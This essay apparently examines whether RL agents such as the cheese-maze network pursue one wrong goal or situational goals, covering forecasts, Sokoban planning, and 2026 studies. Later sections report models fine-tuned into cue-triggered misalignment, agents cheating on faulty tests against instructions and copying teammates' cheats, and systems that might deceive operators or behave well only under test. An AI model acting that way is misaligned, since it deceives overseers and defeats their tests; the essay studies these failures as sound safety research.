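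The Sokoban network seems to pursue a stable goal. It changes which box goes to which target when a plan fails, and it recovers when researchers stop editing its plan. But pushing boxes onto targets was the right thing to do in every training level, and these experiments did not test it against a proxy goal that had earned the same reward. They show that a network can plan consistently in a task with one kind of goal, but leave open whether learning to plan would make an agent settle on one goal if training had rewarded two.

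A planner with one unchanging goal can fail at distant targets because its plan fades before reaching them. The Sokoban network trained only on 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable. Fading plans could also be why the mouse ignores some distant cheese.

### How much depends on the architecture and the task

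A network can represent a plan without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a convolutional network without memory on Sokoban and found that a probe could predict its future box movements about as well as it could for the DRC. That network had 3.07 million parameters, slightly fewer than the cheese-maze network. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in another network without memory, where the plan became more accurate from layer to layer. In two of the four levels they illustrate, this network formed a successful plan by the tenth of its 24 blocks.

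These results weaken Turner's claim that convolutional networks are poorly suited to search, although representing future moves does not prove that a network searches. The cheese-maze network is still at a disadvantage because it has fewer convolutional layers than either of these Sokoban networks and a larger board to cover. It also shrinks its grids until each position covers about three squares of the maze's width, which makes narrow corridors hard to trace. Probes like those of Bush and colleagues could test whether it represents a route to the cheese before turning away.

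A more varied task does not necessarily produce a planner either. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* examines an agent in Craftax, a game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and has about 5 million parameters. Probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but so did probes on the raw observations, and steering with the probes' vectors failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

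The study then retrained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred some of the changed weights back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. The author compares these sets of weights to shards, because each seemed tied to a particular goal and none could be redirected to an arbitrary goal. This is suggestive, but the retraining may have created some of that specialization, so it doesn't show how the agent's earlier habits were organized.

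How these networks represent their targets varies a good deal with the architecture and the task. The much smaller Heist network pursued keys that no longer opened anything, so the attraction to misleading targets looks less specific to the cheese maze. It is still unknown whether a capable planner would keep such attractions. Researchers could test this directly by training a Sokoban-style network with memory on the original cheese mazes, then checking whether it ever plans a complete route to the cheese and still heads for the corner.

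## Forecasting behavior in situations unlike training

A description of the agent is most useful if it lets us predict what the agent will do in an untested maze. Turner's team let outsiders try this just before releasing its first results in 2023. Writing as TurnTrout, Turner described the network and its training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers to post probabilities for dozens of claims about the network.

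### What the forecasters expected

In one question, readers had to divide their credence among three possibilities: the network has a "single mesa objective" that it plans over, it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something weirder than both. In another, they had to estimate how likely the team was to conclude that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the corner. Five people answered the first question, and their answers differed widely.

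| Single objective | Contextual goals | Something weirder | Two sub-policies | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% | Gets stuck between the cheese and the top-right region |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | Goes to the cheese if the maze is small or the cheese is in the top-right quadrant |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% | Goes to the cheese once within about five squares of it |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% | Takes the cheese only if it is fairly close to the corner |
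| 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% | No number | Goes to the cheese within some distance, otherwise to the corner |

The person who put 80 percent on a single objective mentioned recent work on Heist, the game with keys and a gem, and may have answered after the results were out. The person who answered 10/40/50 had already talked to the team about its results and tried to disregard them.

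In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues noted that forecasters had not expected a single misgeneralized goal. This is true of four of the five forecasters, but most of them did not expect the context-dependent description either. If the missing answer in the last row is the remaining 0.5 percent, the credences average 51 percent for something weirder, 27 percent for contextual goals and 22 percent for a single objective.

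The forecasters disagreed much less about how the mouse would behave than about what to call that behavior. Nearly all expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was close enough to something. The person most confident in a single objective also assigned 85 percent probability to two sub-policies, and expected the mouse to leave the top-right region for the cheese and then tend to turn back. A fixed trade-off between cheese and corner cannot produce that reversal. The question did not say what observations would support each answer, so the 80/15/5 and 10/20/70 splits may reflect different definitions more than different expectations.

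### Scoring the behavioral forecasts

The person who answered 10/20/70 also estimated, for each of several distances, the chance that a shorter distance makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese, after controlling for the other distances. The later regressions allow a rough check of six of these forecasts.

| Shorter distance | Forecast | True of this distance alone? | True with all six in the regression? |
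|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Path, decision square to cheese | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Path, cheese to corner square | 92% | Yes | No, the effect reverses |
| Straight line, cheese to 5×5 region | 80% | Yes | No, the effect reverses |
| Path, cheese to 5×5 region | 82% | Yes | No clear effect |

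The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. These six forecasts score an excellent 0.04 if we judge each distance alone. If we control for the other distances, as the question requires, they score 0.39, which is worse than always saying 50 percent.

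The forecaster understood the mouse well but did not allow for how much the distances overlap. The same forecaster did better than Turner's team on another question, giving only a 35 percent chance that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the decision square is closer to the corner. The team had expected that effect, but its first regression found the opposite.

The person who answered 10/40/50 expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter and path distance not to, but the evidence for path distance turned out to be much stronger. Two of the five expected a cutoff distance beyond which the mouse ignores the cheese, but Peli and Alex came to believe that the effect of distance is fairly smooth. The person who answered 10/60/30 came closest to the main finding, predicting that the mouse would be less likely to reach the cheese the farther the cheese was from the top-right region.

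Three of the forecasters gave a 50 to 70 percent chance that the team could cut how often the mouse gets the cheese by 90 percent without much harm to its ability to reach the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of turning toward the cheese by 96 percent. This isn't quite the measure in the question, but the forecasters were probably right that the team could suppress cheese-seeking.

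Many of the questions never got an answer. In the discussion below the results, the team said it had included some of them only to avoid giving away its findings.

### The team's own predictions

TurnTrout said that the team members had each recorded predictions throughout the project and would publish them in a retrospective. Mini and colleagues repeated this promise when they released the results. The retrospective does not seem to have appeared, so most of these predictions remain unknown.

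The write-up does include some of Turner's dated probabilities about editing activations in other systems. Turner first gave a 60 percent probability that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. This fell to 35 percent on 4 March 2023, after a few other vectors had failed in the maze, and rose to 65 percent on 9 March, after further results. Turner later claimed credit for foreseeing the technique's importance for language models. Readers can check that claim because the numbers were public early, but it has little bearing on whether the mouse has one objective or several, since the technique could work in either case. Turner forgot to record a prediction before the most striking test in the maze, which redirected the mouse by changing one activation in channel 55.

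The prediction most relevant to the two descriptions was that cheese nearby in plain view would attract the mouse more than cheese the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. Mini and colleagues said afterward that they had predicted this from shard theory. They gave no probability, so readers cannot tell whether they were nearly certain or thought it only slightly more likely than not.

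When a prediction is announced only after it comes true, readers also cannot tell how many similar predictions failed. Suppose a worthless theory is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. If someone uses it to make four independent predictions, at least one will come true about 94 percent of the time. Reporting only that success afterward provides almost no evidence for the theory. Publishing all four predictions beforehand would let readers count the failures.

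Two details make the team's claim more credible. Turner had proposed this test before the project began, which makes it less likely that the team picked it out of many. The team also reported that it had been wrong about the effect of the decision square's distance from the corner. But the success it announced became doubtful when the effect of straight-line distance disappeared in a second batch of mazes. In the discussion, Turner acknowledged not yet knowing how much credit shard theory deserved, and said this would require going back to the recorded predictions.

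One reader of the prediction post suggested writing down two forecasts for each test, one if an assumption holds and one if it does not. Otherwise, the reader pointed out, forecasters can explain away their errors and keep their favorite assumptions.

### Three mazes unlike training

The same can be done for the descriptions of the mouse. In the table below, an agent with a cheese objective or a corner objective values only that target. In the context-dependent description, the mouse is attracted to both, and its attraction to the cheese is stronger when the cheese is closer to the mouse or to the corner.

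| Maze | Cheese objective | Corner objective | Context-dependent description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese two squares from the start, off the route to a distant corner | Takes the cheese | Goes to the corner | Unclear, because the cheese is close to the mouse but far from the corner |
| Cheese at the bottom right of a large maze | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner | Usually goes to the corner, but takes the cheese more often if the route to it is short |
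| No cheese | No prediction | Goes to the corner | Goes to the top right |

In the first maze, the context-dependent description makes no prediction until someone specifies the strength of each effect, as the fitted regression does. Assuming that the team standardized the distances, the regression predicts a 26 percent chance that the mouse will be attracted to cheese that is one standard deviation closer to the decision square than average by both measures, but 2.5 standard deviations farther from the corner. One forecaster gave a 55 percent chance that the mouse would quickly find the cheese in at least half of very large mazes with cheese in the bottom-left corner, because noticing nearby cheese might trigger cheese-seeking. In the only published maze of this kind, Mini and colleagues saw the mouse ignore cheese two squares away. This counts against a pure cheese objective, but one maze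 can't settle the forecast.

The second kind of maze separates the two pure objectives most clearly, and the network's behavior matches neither. It takes cheese outside the training region in most mazes with a decision square, but ignores it in many others. The size-1 and size-2 networks come much closer to a pure corner objective. A single objective that values both destinations is harder to rule out.

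Nobody seems to have published how often the mouse reaches cheese in the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes. A forecaster put a 75 percent probability on a success rate below a third and later asked the team for the figure, but the team did not provide it. The mouse's overall success rate of 71.4 percent covers mazes of every size, so it can't be used to check this forecast. Running the existing network in a thousand large mazes with cheese in each of these corners would measure the missing rate.

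Removing the cheese does little to distinguish a corner objective from the context-dependent description, because both predict that the mouse will head for the top right, and it usually does. When Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of 100 mazes, the network gave higher probabilities to paths leading to squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner. This counts against a pure cheese objective, unless the mouse goes there to look for cheese, which would be strange because the image it receives shows the whole maze.

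Every outcome in these mazes fits at least one of the two pure objectives, so no single result favors the context-dependent description over both. Only a pattern across mazes can support it, such as the mouse taking the cheese in one position and ignoring it in another, and a researcher testing the description has to predict which positions those will be.

### What each description means for safety

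If a system has one wrong objective, a single well-chosen test can expose it. Someone who saw the size-1 network walk past the cheese to an empty corner could predict its behavior in nearly every other maze. The danger is that the system may pursue the same objective competently wherever it operates. Langosco and colleagues point out that an advanced system with a misaligned goal may also seek power or deceive its operators to achieve it. Such a system might behave well in any test it recognized, so detection is easy only for systems that don't hide their goals.

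If a system has several situational influences, we can infer little about its behavior in one setting from its good behavior in another. Suppose something in 1 percent of real situations triggers bad behavior. A hundred tests drawn at random from real situations would miss it 37 percent of the time. If every test came from a setting where the trigger never occurs, no number of tests would find it.

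This view also offers some hope that the intended goal may partly survive. The mouse still gets the cheese in most mazes, and further training might strengthen its existing response to cheese. Forecasters disagreed about whether the team could easily turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker with less than a tenth of the original training compute. Two gave probabilities of 80 and 85 percent, one gave 30 percent, and the person who favored "something weirder" gave 0.001 percent. That person argued that more training would make the network's rules of thumb work in a wider range of mazes, but that even stranger mazes would still confuse it. Mini and colleagues do not report trying this further training.

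If an agent pursues the intended goal in only some unfamiliar situations, how safe it is depends on where it fails to do so. A mouse that misses the cheese in three mazes out of ten has a minor fault. An AI system that is honest except when it has access to something valuable may be no safer than one that is always dishonest, and it is harder to catch.

The context-dependent description is also too flexible if its defenders can add influences after seeing the behavior. Ten features, each present or absent, distinguish 1,024 kinds of situation, and a description that can assign a different goal to each will fit almost anything. Turner answered, in the discussion of the work by Mini and colleagues, that we can predict which goals a situation activates by asking which past rewards it resembles. This restriction is useful, but someone still has to decide which resemblances matter, and the same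 reasoning led the team to its wrong prediction about the decision square. To be testable, a forecast must specify the feature and the direction and approximate size of its effect.

### Language models that behave well until a cue appears

Turner also thought in 2023 that shard theory predicts the behavior of the language model GPT-4 better than a single objective does, and offered to bet on it. Language models are a poor match for the maze network because they are vastly larger, first learn to imitate human text, and can take new instructions with each prompt. Developers also want them to act differently in different contexts, so a change in behavior between prompts is not in itself evidence for shard theory. Experiments on them can still show whether tests in one setting predict behavior in another.

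Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. They then asked eight general questions, 100 times each, in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. After training on a mix with 20 percent poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 percent were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

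A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues mixed examples of insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. With only 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 31.2 percent, when a prompt told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text. In a variant where the insecure code came first, code-related cues still produced misaligned answers after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples.

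These results resemble what the context-dependent description predicts, because the bad behavior returns in situations that share features with the training that produced it. They also illustrate its main practical warning, since a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong. But the researchers put the link between fish and poison in the data themselves, and they trained the models to imitate examples rather than rewarding their actions. The cues that trigger bad behavior can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, training examples came with instructions meant to make the bad behavior seem acceptable, and later instructions of a similar form triggered misalignment even when they had the opposite meaning.

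Misbehavior can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade this. When agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents with the same model weights cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent after seeing only honest work.

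A single objective, such as getting work accepted, could explain this if the record changed only the agent's beliefs about which work will pass. That explanation is harder to reconcile with another experiment, in which an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. After seeing a cheat that the record nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 of 172 agents cheated anyway. The record should have discouraged an agent that cared only about acceptance. Vaid suggests that the record may act both as permission and as a demonstration of how to cheat.

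These experiments test forecasts better than the maze exercise does, because Vaid registered them in advance. The prediction that acceptance would drive copying was largely right. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Most of the copying persisted, however, so acceptance was far from the only cause.

The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. This is strong evidence about its behavior in that setting, but a model that resists one trigger may respond to another. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

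### Whether errors become more consistent as models improve

The one-objective description would be more worrying if the mistakes of capable systems increasingly pointed in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

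Bias is the part of the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the part that comes from differences between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. These models are all from 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

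Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were still less consistent, although their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

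This weakens the case for expecting one stable wrong objective, but it does not equally support situational goals, because the score measures differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in a given maze with probability *p*. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A mouse that always takes cheese near the corner and never takes it elsewhere makes errors only in mazes where *p* is 0. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0, the same as for a mouse that always goes to the corner. The score cannot distinguish situational goals from a single wrong goal if the agent is consistent within each situation.

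Hägele and colleagues also warn that their tasks had clear correct answers and little mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They expect such mismatches, where they exist, to account for more of the error as models improve, because better models will make fewer random mistakes and follow the flawed training objective more closely. The cheese maze differs because the reward was correct but the training mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its usual location. To measure how this kind of error changes with capability, researchers would need to train agents of different sizes on the same ambiguous mazes, then run each many times with the cheese in unfamiliar places.
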